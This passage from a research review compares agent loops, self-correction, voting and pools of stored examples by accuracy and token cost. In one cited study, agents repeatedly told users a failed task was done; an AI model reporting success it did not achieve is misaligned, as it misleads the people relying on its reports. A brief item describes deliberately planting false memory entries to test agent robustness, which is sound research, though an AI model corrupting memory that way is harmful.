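| Three runs and a vote | 44.4%, 27,846 | 63.3%, 10,752 | 79.2%, 11,434 |
| Three runs, merged by the model | 42.8%, 35,398 | 66.7%, 15,037 | 87.7%, 13,945 |
| Reflexion, up to seven runs | 46.0%, 46,567 | 78.4%, 18,715 | 84.7%, 5,676 |

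Reflexion scored 7.7 points higher than a single ReAct run on HotpotQA, using 5.08 times as many tokens, and 16.2 points higher on FEVER, using 5.34 times as many. But the program stopped retrying as soon as its answer matched the label, as in Shinn and colleagues' own HotpotQA test. Simhadri acknowledges that this makes Reflexion's accuracy look higher and its token use look lower.

The effect could be especially large on FEVER, which has only three possible answers: Wikipedia supports the claim, refutes it, or doesn't settle it. A program that tried each answer in turn until one matched the label would score 100% within three attempts, without reading anything. Reflexion had seven attempts and still missed about a fifth of the questions. Simhadri examined 97 expensive failures from one batch of 500 FEVER questions. All of them had run out of attempts, and in 84 the model had kept giving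 the same answer.

On HotpotQA, voting gained more accuracy per extra token than Reflexion, even though the comparison favored Reflexion. Voting gained 6.1 points over a single run at 3.04 times the tokens, or about 3,100 extra tokens per point, compared with about 4,900 for Reflexion. It also used fewer tokens in total than Reflexion, although Simhadri's discussion says it used more. Voting needed an extra model call to group answers with different wording. Its accuracy varied by several points between repetitions, so it is uncertain which method is more accurate.

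The GSM8K results seem to contradict Mirzaei's. A single revision raised accuracy by 10.2 points for only 28% more tokens, while voting over three ReAct runs added only 3.5 points. The ReAct format may explain this. A score of 75.7% is low for a 2025 model on grade-school maths, and forcing the work into short calculator steps probably caused some of the errors. Having the model read three runs and write a final answer, instead of voting, added 12 points. The two methods that ended with a call outside the ReAct format gained the most on GSM8K, apparently because that call corrected errors the format had caused. Simhadri did not test a plain chain of thought, which would have shown how much the format lowered accuracy.

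### When a program can check each answer

Simhadri let only Reflexion use the label. *Are Retrials All You Need?* (Potamitis and Arora, 2025) ran a fairer test by giving plain retries the same help. Each method tried every problem once, then retried the failures until its budget ran out. Plain retries started again with no notes or feedback. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, retrying a chain of thought gave better results for the money than Reflexion or Tree of Thoughts on Game of 24, HumanEval and HotpotQA. It solved 94% of the Game of 24 puzzles.

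Plain retries stopped improving early on HumanEval and HotpotQA, and Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion to overtake them on HumanEval with a larger budget. Retrying also requires a reliable way to check answers. A program can easily confirm that a formula equals 24, but the HotpotQA check again used the hidden label.

Dong and Shigida (2026), in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*, compared an agent loop with independent sampling on 216 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site. They allowed $2 per problem in one comparison and 50 calls in another. The loop was SWE-agent, which can write, run and debug code in a terminal. The sampling method, which they call "k-shot", makes k independent attempts of one call each. Unlike "few-shot" prompting, it includes no demonstrations in the prompt.

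The independent attempts solved more problems than the agent for the same money or the same number of calls. Splitting the budget among three shorter agent runs didn't change the result. Prompt caching was on throughout, so the cost of resending text does not explain the gap. In failed runs, the agent often settled on a slow algorithm or kept adjusting an approach that could not work.

Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for choosing between methods. If one attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget C pays for C/c attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is

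(1 − p)^(C/c)

The best method is therefore the one with the highest −ln(1 − p)/c. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 solved one of the easier problems in just under 30% of single attempts. At 30%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 97% of the time. An agent run that uses ten times as many tokens as one attempt would have to succeed more than 97% of the time to be worth choosing.

The rule assumes that a judge can recognise a success and that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. It favours independent attempts much less when p is tiny, since at p = 0.1% fifty attempts have only about a 5% chance of producing a success. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for loops on these grounds, because once the easier problems are solved, each further one often takes exponentially more independent attempts. A loop could do better on such problems if its feedback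 led the model to a solution it would almost never write from scratch.

A loop that receives useful feedback may also be worth running for a while and then restarting. In *WybeCoder* (2026), GPT-5 wrote programs and formally proved them correct. Separate attempts became the better choice after 22 calls for an ordinary sequential agent, but only after 1,200 calls for a system that divided the problem among several agents.

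Dong and Shigida tested only one agent framework, and they don't extend their conclusion to work such as fixing a bug in a large project. There the model first has to find the relevant files, whereas a Codeforces problem statement contains everything the solver needs.

### Tests on 2026 models

*How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five inexpensive reasoning models and counted every call toward the cost. Two of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B, had enough room in their context windows for a round of Self-Refine.

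On 60 hard maths problems, that round raised Flash's score from 46 to 48 and lowered Qwen3-Next's from 31 to 30. One of Flash's two gains came from replacing an empty answer. The round cost Flash 9.6 cents per problem, compared with 5.1 cents for a single answer. A vote of three solved 50 problems but cost 14.4 cents per problem, so it's unclear from this study which is better value. Yang and colleagues capped each method's tokens but did not match the amounts spent. They included a vote of two at about the same cost as Self-Refine, but the program keeps the first answer when the two differ, so such a vote can hardly improve on a single answer.

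Self-review clearly hurt performance on tasks that required action. Flash completed 78 of 160 tasks in a set of simulated apps when it worked normally, and 55 when it had to review its progress after every two steps. The cost per task rose from 2 cents to 3. Both versions were loops and received the apps' responses, so the difference came from the added self-review.

Program output was more useful, at least for choosing between attempts. Each of the five models wrote two programs for each of 100 programming problems, and the program that passed more of the examples in the problem statement became the answer. Across the 500 results, this gained 31 correct answers and lost none. A round of Self-Refine on the same problems gained none for either of the two models that ran it.

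Extra money was often best spent on a stronger model. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 of the maths problems in one attempt, at 10.3 cents each. Flash's best result was 52 problems at 17.6 cents each, using three attempts and another call to choose among them. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, about half the price, Flash was cheaper than Opus but still less accurate.

None of these models had special training for the loops they ran. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model to write programs, judge whether they were right and revise them, using test results as the reward. Their full system makes 16 separate attempts at a problem, with up to 16 rounds of checking and revision in each, and picks one program. On 456 hard programming problems, that program was right about as often as at least one of 16 single answers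 from the model without the loop. Matching the system with those single answers would require a perfect judge to choose among them. But the system used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem, several times as many as 16 single answers would take, so the comparison doesn't hold tokens equal. Judging seems to have been the skill that needed training, since the model often accepted wrong programs beforehand. After training, 89% of the programs it accepted were right, up from 78%.

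### No study with a prebuilt pool

These studies support Sun and colleagues' complaint that loops use too much compute for what they achieve, at least on maths. They don't show that a prebuilt pool of demonstrations would do better, because none of them compared loops with one. Repeated sampling, which doesn't need a pool, was the method that beat the loops.

A fair test would give the pool and the loop the same token budget. In the previous section's example without caching, the loop's budget would be enough for four calls with demonstrations and a vote among their answers. The original self-consistency experiments combined demonstrations and voting in this way, but did not compare the method with a loop.

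The test would also need a third method, a vote among answers written without demonstrations. Its shorter prompts would allow at least as many attempts for the same money, and recent models gain little from demonstrations on standard maths problems. Plain voting might therefore well beat the pool on those problems, even if the pool beat the loop. The pool would have a better chance on tasks such as classifying translation errors, where GPT-4.1 still benefited from examples.

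## What happens when a step or an example is wrong?

An error in an agent loop affects only one query, while a wrong example in a pool can affect many. A tool result or a failed test may expose the loop's error before the model answers, but models also repeat their mistakes and build on them. A model that uses pooled examples in a single call has no chance to find out that one is wrong, but deleting that example fixes the problem for all later queries.

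Loops and pools can have the same average error rate but differ in how their errors are grouped. If each of 1,000 loop runs has an independent 5% chance of failing, about 50 will fail, and the number will rarely fall outside 36 to 64. If a pool instead has a 5% chance of containing a fault that ruins all 1,000 answers, the expected number of failures is still 50, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000. Real examples are rarely that harmful, but failures with a common cause still occur in groups. Voting does little to prevent these failures, because attempts that use the same prompt are all exposed to its faults.

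### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

If each step of a task succeeds with probability p and nothing repairs a mistake, all T steps succeed with probability p^T. At 95% per step, a six-step run succeeds 74% of the time and a 40-step run only 13%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

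H = ln s / ln p

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its success rate over the whole task falls to half after 69 steps. At 99.9%, that takes 693 steps, so small gains in reliability per step make much longer tasks possible.

The formula assumes that p stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a list of words, each with a number. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the test, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake.

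To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, in larger models too. Because the researchers set the error rate themselves, this is good evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones.

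Models that reason before answering did not have this problem, so it may matter less for loops built on current reasoning models. But in real tasks a mistake can also have effects that better reasoning afterwards doesn't undo, such as a deleted file.

### Repeated actions

An agent can also get stuck repeating the same step. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, counted how often agents repeat a tool call with the same arguments and get exactly the same result. They did not count repeated calls that return something new, such as a second look at a page that has changed. In one run, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It made the same call for the next unvisited server three times and got the same server each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited.

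The tasks came from CodeGym, which turns coding problems into exercises that an agent solves through tool calls. The program summarised older steps once the history grew long. With these summaries, 57.3% of Qwen3-8B's runs contained at least one repeated action. Those runs had 6.5 repeated actions on average and took 10.5 more actions and 11,000 more tokens than runs without repeats. The token figure counts each piece of text once, but a loop resends its history, so the difference in cost would be larger.

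Runs with repeats also failed more often in all six models, as this table of failure rates in per cent shows.

| Model | Runs with repeats | Runs without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6 | 11.7 |

This is an association, and hard tasks probably cause both the repeats and the failures. A second experiment gives a better idea of how much harm the repeats do. Chen and colleagues trained models to avoid them, using each repeated action as a bad example and the next new action in the same run as a good one. The share of Qwen3-8B runs with repeats fell from 57.3% to 6.1% and token use fell by almost half, but the success rate only rose from 25.1% to 25.9%.

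For this model, the repeated calls seem to have been mostly a symptom of failure rather than its cause. The trained model often stopped sooner. At points where the original model had got stuck, the trained one submitted an answer 24% of the time, up from 3.6%. A program that refused repeated calls didn't help much either, with a success rate of 25.3%. But the same training raised the success rates of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models by about seven points. Repeats may do more harm to a model that is good enough to use the steps saved by avoiding them.

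Shortening the history made repeats more common. When Qwen3-8B could see the full history, only 29.0% of its runs contained a repeat. Chen and colleagues also took 300 shortened histories and removed the record of the latest completed action. The model then repeated that action in 48.8% of samples, compared with 3.3% when the record was there. Trimming a loop's history saves tokens, as Xiao and colleagues showed, but it can make the agent redo work if it removes the record of a completed action. Keeping the record doesn't always prevent this, since a quarter of the runs with summaries repeated a call that was still in the prompt word for word.

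### Reflexion's repeated notes

Reflexion's notes on failed attempts help only if they lead the model to try something new. *Enhancing Language Model Agents Using Diversity of Thoughts* (Lingam, Omidvar Tehrani and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the notes on the same problem were. Each note was converted into a vector and every pair was compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.83 both on HumanEval with Llama 3.1 70B and on 40 hard LeetCode programming problems with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

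Notes about the same program are bound to resemble each other, so an average similarity of 0.83 doesn't by itself show that they were redundant. But the average fell to 0.48 and 0.62 when Lingam and colleagues asked for several different notes in a single call. Their method solved 50.0% of the LeetCode problems, compared with 42.5% for Reflexion, which did no better than a single attempt without notes.

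The gain is only three problems out of 40, and the new method cost twice as much to run. It also writes a separate program for each note, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts. Giving Reflexion more rounds made little difference, though, which suggests that repetition was at least part of the problem.

### Wrong examples in a pool

Sun and colleagues tested wrong examples in the Iter-CoT paper, *Enhancing Chain-of-Thoughts Prompting with Iterative Bootstrapping in Large Language Models*, though the test is now mainly of historical interest. They filled GPT-3.5-turbo's prompt with questions the model had answered wrongly and its faulty reasoning. Average accuracy on the three datasets they used to test the parts of Iter-CoT was 68.4%, compared with 71.4% with examples solved at the first attempt and 79.1% with the full method.

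Neither comparison isolates the effect of the errors. Examples solved at the first attempt come from easier, less useful questions, so the three-point gap probably understates the harm. The full method also made the reasoning more complete, so the gap of almost eleven points overstates it.

The fairest comparison is with the examples from plain retries, which used the same questions as the wrong examples and scored 73.5%. Compared with those, the errors lowered accuracy by about five points. On GSM8K alone, with all eight examples wrong, accuracy fell by 4.4 points. If the harm is proportional to the number of wrong examples, one wrong example among eight would lower GSM8K accuracy by about half a point.

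Two studies from 2022 found that faulty examples can do even less harm. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels barely reduced accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that models shown examples with invalid reasoning still achieved more than 80% of the performance they reached with valid ones, as long as the steps were relevant and in a sensible order.

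These results are compatible if an example helps in more than one way. It shows the model what an answer should look like and how much working to write out, which a wrong example can do as well as a right one. It also provides a method to copy, and an error in the method matters. A model that can already tell positive film reviews from negative ones may only need to see which labels to use, but a model that can't reliably solve a problem may be more likely to copy the example's method, including any errors.

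A model's ability seems to affect how much wrong examples harm it, since garbled examples made little difference to the largest model that Cheng and colleagues tested. The similarity between example and query probably matters too. In the Auto-CoT case about the chef, GPT-3 copied the mistake in the similar examples but not the one in the random examples. A single wrong example may therefore do almost no harm on average but a lot of harm on the few queries that resemble it.

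### Mistakes in stored agent runs

Some agents save their own past runs and retrieve the ones most similar to each new task. The pool keeps growing, and its examples closely resemble the new tasks, so copied mistakes should be more common.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested this with three agents that used GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. Each agent began with 100 to 180 stored runs and put one to four similar ones in the prompt for each new task. The researchers varied which new runs the agents stored. The table shows success rates in per cent.

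| Runs in the memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original runs only | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every new run as well | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| New runs that a model judged good | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| New runs that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Agents performed worse when every run was stored as an example than when no new runs were stored. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. If the stored output is wrong, the agent is likely to make a similar mistake, and the program then saves that run as an example for the next task.

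To measure this effect, Xiong and colleagues repeated the driving test with the same retrieved tasks but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. The driving agent immediately did better. When the memory stored everything, the gap between it and the corrected version kept widening as the test went on. With strict checks, the gap shrank and eventually disappeared. In this respect a growing memory behaves like a loop, except that mistakes carry forward from one query to the next. A pool that never changes after it is built can't deteriorate this way.

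Studies also found that agents rely heavily on stored material. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), Gemini-based web agents explicitly mentioned a retrieved entry in over 95% of tasks, and GPT-based agents did so in over 75%. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) tested five memory systems on 76 programming tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without a memory. After reading the failed runs, the researchers attributed 115 failures to the stored material. In some, the agent applied an old fix to the wrong component, and in others it kept following the old solution despite evidence that it didn't fit.

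A wrong record does less damage when the agent has other evidence. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted false values in an agent's memory. The failure rate rose by 68 percentage points when nothing else in the memory supported the right answer, but by only 10 points when other records or images did. This suggests that a pool should not depend on a single example for any important method.

Wrong guidance can also be little worse than none. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, gave an agent written procedures for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps. The agent succeeded on 40% of tasks with correct procedures, 20% with incorrect ones and 23% with none. It therefore completed about one fewer task with incorrect procedures than with none, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent lost more by not having correct procedures.

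### Examples that go out of date

An example can become wrong when the tool it uses changes, even if no one edits the example. For *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) built a simple calendar, task list and mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. In one case, the new version of a calendar tool used a field named "guests" instead of "attendees". The agent had already scheduled one event with the old version, and it wrote "attendees" again for the next one, although the tool's current description listed "guests". The calendar ignored the unknown field and saved the event without participants, but the agent reported success.

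Across six models, earlier experience helped when it was still valid and hurt when it was outdated. Some changes altered what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, and the documentation didn't explain this. In those cases, agents without experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, often by guessing correctly. Agents with valid experience succeeded in every task, and those with outdated experience succeeded in 23%.

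Better documentation didn't solve the problem. When the documentation contained the answer, new agents succeeded in 88–100% of tasks, depending on the type of change, while agents with outdated experience succeeded in 26–49%. Experienced agents looked something up before making their first change in at most 6% of runs. In 347 of 348 failed runs with complete documentation, the agent told the user that the task was done.

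These agents were all running in loops and could have checked what they had saved, but the tool returned no error and they didn't look, so the mistake remained. Examples of how to use a tool can become wrong when the tool changes, so a builder needs to review them whenever that happens. Worked solutions to arithmetic problems don't have this weakness, since the rules of arithmetic stay the same.

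### Repairing a pool and repairing a run

Checking a pool usually costs far less than checking every run. Xu and colleagues found that having the agent inspect each result after writing it worked, but took more than twice as many model calls. If checks doubled the six-step loop in the earlier cost example to twelve steps, the cost per query without caching would rise from 1.8 to about 5 cents, adding $324 over 10,000 queries. One person could read eight worked examples in an hour or less, though that would catch only errors in the examples, not those the model makes while answering.

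With a larger pool, the builder first has to find the faulty examples. Xiong and colleagues used each example's track record. Their program deletes an example once it has appeared in more than n prompts and the average result of those tasks is at or below a threshold β:

(1/f) · Σ Φ_m ≤ β

Here f is the number of times the program has retrieved the example, and Φ_m is the score of the m-th task that used it. Combined with checks against known answers, deletion raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% for the hospital agent, from 63.3% to 67.7% for the network agent, and by less than a point for the driving agent. With a model as the judge, however, deletion lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%. A good example can also have low scores because it happened to be used mostly with hard tasks.

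*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a more direct method, running the same task with and without the suspect entry. One entry allowed an agent to drop a ball only if the target location was "valid", which the agent had no way to check. The agent kept picking up and dropping the same ball. Deleting that condition restored its score on the task and improved its score on a related task. Another entry, a rule to keep only the main director of a film, led an agent to reject the right answer to a question about a composer. The rule was sound for questions about directors, so the method kept it. Each test takes two runs of the task, but it can identify the faulty clause, while a track record can only identify the whole entry.

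Deleting an entry may also remove something the agent needs. In *StateWise* (2026), which tested 150 cases, agents scored 80.7% on task completion when a key record was correct and 45.3% when it was missing, which was only modestly better than when it was wrong. A builder who deletes the only example of a method should therefore try to replace it.

Deleting a faulty entry also doesn't fully remove the error if the entry has already shaped others. An agent may follow a wrong rule, save the run, and later derive the same rule from it. In most of the six settings Wang and colleagues examined, rules derived from runs guided by poorly performing rules were more likely to perform poorly themselves. They don't claim causation, since difficult tasks could make both sets of rules perform poorly.

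On ALFWorld, discarding the derived rules after each task while keeping the runs raised Llama 4 Scout's success rate from 26.7% to 54.7% and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 92.7% to 96.0%. The same concern arises for a prebuilt pool when earlier examples help produce later ones, as in a second round of bootstrapping in DSPy. The builder would then have to recheck the later examples too.

Examples can also teach an agent to catch its own mistakes. When Xu and colleagues added one checking step to a handwritten record of an earlier task, agents copied the check along with the old call, which removed most of the harm from outdated experience. A builder could add such a step to every example of tool use, but every run would then need extra calls.

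## How much does each approach depend on the model that judges answers?

A loop depends on its evaluator far more than a pool does, because a misjudgement on a live query can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Without labels, models have mostly judged their own answers too poorly for self-correction to improve reasoning much. But even a decent evaluator will let many wrong examples into a pool if the model usually gets the pool's questions wrong.

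### Evaluator errors in a loop and in a pool

Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p. The evaluator accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability f. If the evaluator rejects the answer, the model revises it. The revision corrects a wrong answer with probability r and leaves a right answer right with probability q.

A loop gains when the first answer is wrong, the evaluator rejects it and the revision fixes it. It loses when the evaluator rejects a right answer and the revision spoils it. One round therefore changes accuracy by

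(1 − p)(1 − f)r − p(1 − a)(1 − q)

A pool stores what the evaluator accepts. Out of all answers, a share pa is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted, so the wrong share of the pool is

(1 − p)f / (pa + (1 − p)f)

The table applies both formulas to a few cases, with r = 0.3 and q = 0.7 throughout.

| Case | p | a | f | Change from one loop round | Wrong share of the pool |
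|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +1.2 points | 10% |
| More false rejections | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1.2 points | 11% |
| More false acceptances | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.6 points | 12% |
| Hard questions | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +11.7 points | 51% |
| Labels | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | +6.0 points | 0% |
| Evaluator accepts everything | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 20% |

Lowering a, the share of right answers the judge accepts, from 0.9 to 0.8 turns the loop's gain into a loss but hardly affects the pool. If the judge rejects a right answer, someone building a pool can simply try another question, but a loop may replace that answer with a wrong one. In this example, raising the false rejection rate by ten points lowers the loop's accuracy by 2.4 points, while the same increase in the false acceptance rate lowers it by only 0.6, because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

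Hard questions suit an agent loop because it has many wrong answers to correct and few right ones to change by mistake. They are a problem for a prebuilt pool because most of the answers that reach the evaluator are wrong.

The formulas unrealistically assume that the rates are fixed and errors are independent, so that a hard question is no harder to judge than an easy one and a second check is as likely to catch a mistake as the first. The share of wrong examples in a pool also doesn't directly measure the harm they do, since one wrong example among eight probably lowers the GSM8K score by about half a point.

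### Self-correction with and without labels

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much of the reported benefit of self-correction came from labels, which are the known correct answers. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the program stopped as soon as the answer matched the label. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in per cent. CommonSenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

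| Model and dataset | First answer | With labels | Two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

As in Reflexion's HotpotQA test, labels ensure that accuracy can't fall, but they also let random guessing raise the score. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program told that its first answer was wrong could guess at random among the other four and find the right one within two tries half the time. Such guessing alone would have raised GPT-3.5's score by about 12 points, and the actual gain was 13.9.

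Without labels, every score in the table fell. GPT-3.5 kept its original answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K questions, but when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than to fix a wrong one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot properly judge their own reasoning. They suggest that on CommonSenseQA, the request to review may have biased the model towards another plausible option.

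The wording of the review prompt affected accuracy considerably. Llama-2-70B's first answers on GSM8K were 62.0% correct. After one round of review, its accuracy fell to 43.5% with one prompt and 58.0% with another, and no prompt raised it above 62.0%.

Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses a simpler version of the loop formula. It has one rate for fixing wrong answers, c, which corresponds to (1 − f)r, and one for spoiling right ones, γ, which corresponds to (1 − a)(1 − q). Revision helps only if

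c > γ · p / (1 − p)

At a starting accuracy of 75%, c has to be more than three times γ, and at 95%, more than 19 times. This is a serious obstacle for strong models, which have few mistakes left to fix.

On GSM8K, for example, GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 questions correctly at first and 183 after one round of revision without labels. Because only nine answers were originally wrong, Reitich can calculate that revision changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. Even if GPT-4 had fixed all nine mistakes, changing 9% of its right answers to wrong ones would have been enough to produce the loss. With labels, the score rose to 195, so revision corrected exactly four answers.

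Revision sometimes helped without labels when first answers were less reliable. In *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024) had ChatGPT write four independent answers, criticise each one and then write a final answer. This avoids repeated requests, which hint to the model that its last answer was wrong. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, an automatic score for similarity to the reference answer rose from 66.8 to 72.8. But on HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.2%.

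In a follow-up on HotpotQA, the researchers controlled how many of ten candidate answers were right. Reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the candidates were right on easy questions, 30% on medium ones and 50% on hard ones. The formula also predicts that revision helps less as p rises, but the higher cutoffs on harder questions suggest that the other rates change too.

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected itself on general tasks using only feedback from a prompted model. Self-correction did work when the model had reliable outside feedback, had been trained for it at large scale, or was given tasks unusually well suited to it.

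### Self-correction in newer models

Results from 2026 are more mixed, but revision without labels is still risky. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about cause and correlation). Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and dataset: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

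When asked to reconsider its answers on BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its right ones to wrong. Its accuracy still fell because 89% of its first answers were right, so it made 159 new mistakes and only 122 corrections. In a comparison of five prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and more forceful instructions to reconsider lowered it more.

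Some of the large gains look doubtful. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but 17.4% is far below what this model normally scores, so many of its first answers were probably incomplete or in the wrong format. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) describes this problem in two large models. In one, Hy3, a second pass raised the GSM8K score by 8 points and the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 27.5. But the model never changed its answer on questions where the scoring program could read both answers, so the gains came only from making unreadable answers readable. The samples were small and partly incomplete, but it is easy to check the readable answers separately, and any study that reports a gain from revision should do so. The ten-point gain from one revision in Simhadri's GSM8K test may be a similar case.

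Language models can correct some of their own errors. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested a model on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Self-correction raised accuracy by 2.3 points to 73.9%. Nearly all the changes were on questions where the right answer was "neither", and accuracy on those rose from 59.4% to 66.1%.

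The same experiment supports the structure of the loop formula. On the "neither" questions, the model almost never changed an answer it had judged right. It changed 72.7% of the wrong answers it had judged wrong, and 40.1% of the right answers it had judged wrong. The 40.1% figure puts q at about 0.6 here, so false rejections did reduce accuracy, but they were rare enough for the gains to outweigh the losses.

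The rates vary between rounds and between models. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that over repeated rounds, models flagged more of their wrong answers but left fewer of their right ones alone, and eventually they spoiled more answers than they corrected. A multi-round loop can therefore do worse than the formula predicts from first-round rates. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites evidence that stronger models fix a smaller share of their own errors than weaker ones, because the errors that remain are harder. If so, r falls as p rises, and both changes make self-correction less worthwhile.

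Reitich found that the rates also depend on what else is in the prompt. Llama 3.2's accuracy on 500 arithmetic problems fell from 83.8% to 67.4% when the prompt included Mistral's solution to each problem. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it was given Llama's solutions. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's rates measured in one loop will hold in another.

### Evaluators that accept too much

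If a model approves all its own answers, a loop neither helps nor harms. When Mirzaei ran Reflexion with the smallest Qwen2.5 model, it never retried, although 26% of its GSM8K answers and 54% of its MATH-500 answers were wrong. In the formula, a and f were both 1. A developer who looked only at the final accuracy would not have noticed that the model never retried.

The model with 3 billion parameters, by contrast, accepted its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions but only 31% of MATH-500 questions. Judging by its score with a single chain of thought, about 61% of its first answers on MATH-500 should have been right, so it must have rejected at least half of its right answers. Reflexion got one more question right out of 150 than the single chain of thought and used almost five times as many tokens.

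Zhang found a similar case in OLMo-3-7B, which scored 533 out of 1,319 on GSM8K both before and after revision. The program replaced an answer only if the model's output included an explicit request for a change, and none did in the 1,301 cases where that rule applied. An unchanged score can mean that corrections and new mistakes cancelled out or that no answers were revised, so developers should log how often a loop revises answers.

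Leniency also occurs in larger models and outside maths. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The odds of a misjudgement were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right. In a loop, this mostly wastes calls. In a pool built without labels, leniency is the worse kind of error, because the model would approve nearly everything and the builder would store wrong answers as examples.

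### Choosing an answer or counting votes

Mirzaei also separated the effect of judgement from that of extra attempts. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and picked the one it judged most likely to be right. For comparison, a program took the most common answer from the same eight solutions. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Model size and dataset | Model chooses | Program counts |
|---|---|---|
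| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3 billion, GSM8K | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7 billion, GSM8K | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7 billion, MATH-500 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

Counting did better every time. The gap was clear for the two smaller models, but at 7 billion parameters it was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the problem was a bias toward whichever solution came first, which the smallest model chose about three-quarters of the time.

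The gap seems to have closed because larger models chose the most common answer more often, not because they got better at choosing when to depart from it. On GSM8K, the smallest model chose a different answer on 30 questions and the largest on 8. When the largest model's choice differed from the most common answer and one of the two was correct, the model's choice was correct 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. It would have to be correct in more than half of these cases to be more accurate than taking the most common answer.

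That evidence comes from very few questions, and one result conflicts with it. On the 109 MATH-500 questions that every method finished, the largest model's choices beat voting at equal cost by 2.7 points, so larger models may be better at judging their own solutions. Mirzaei also tested only one short prompt, and asking the model to score each solution separately might have worked better.

### Retrying until an answer passes

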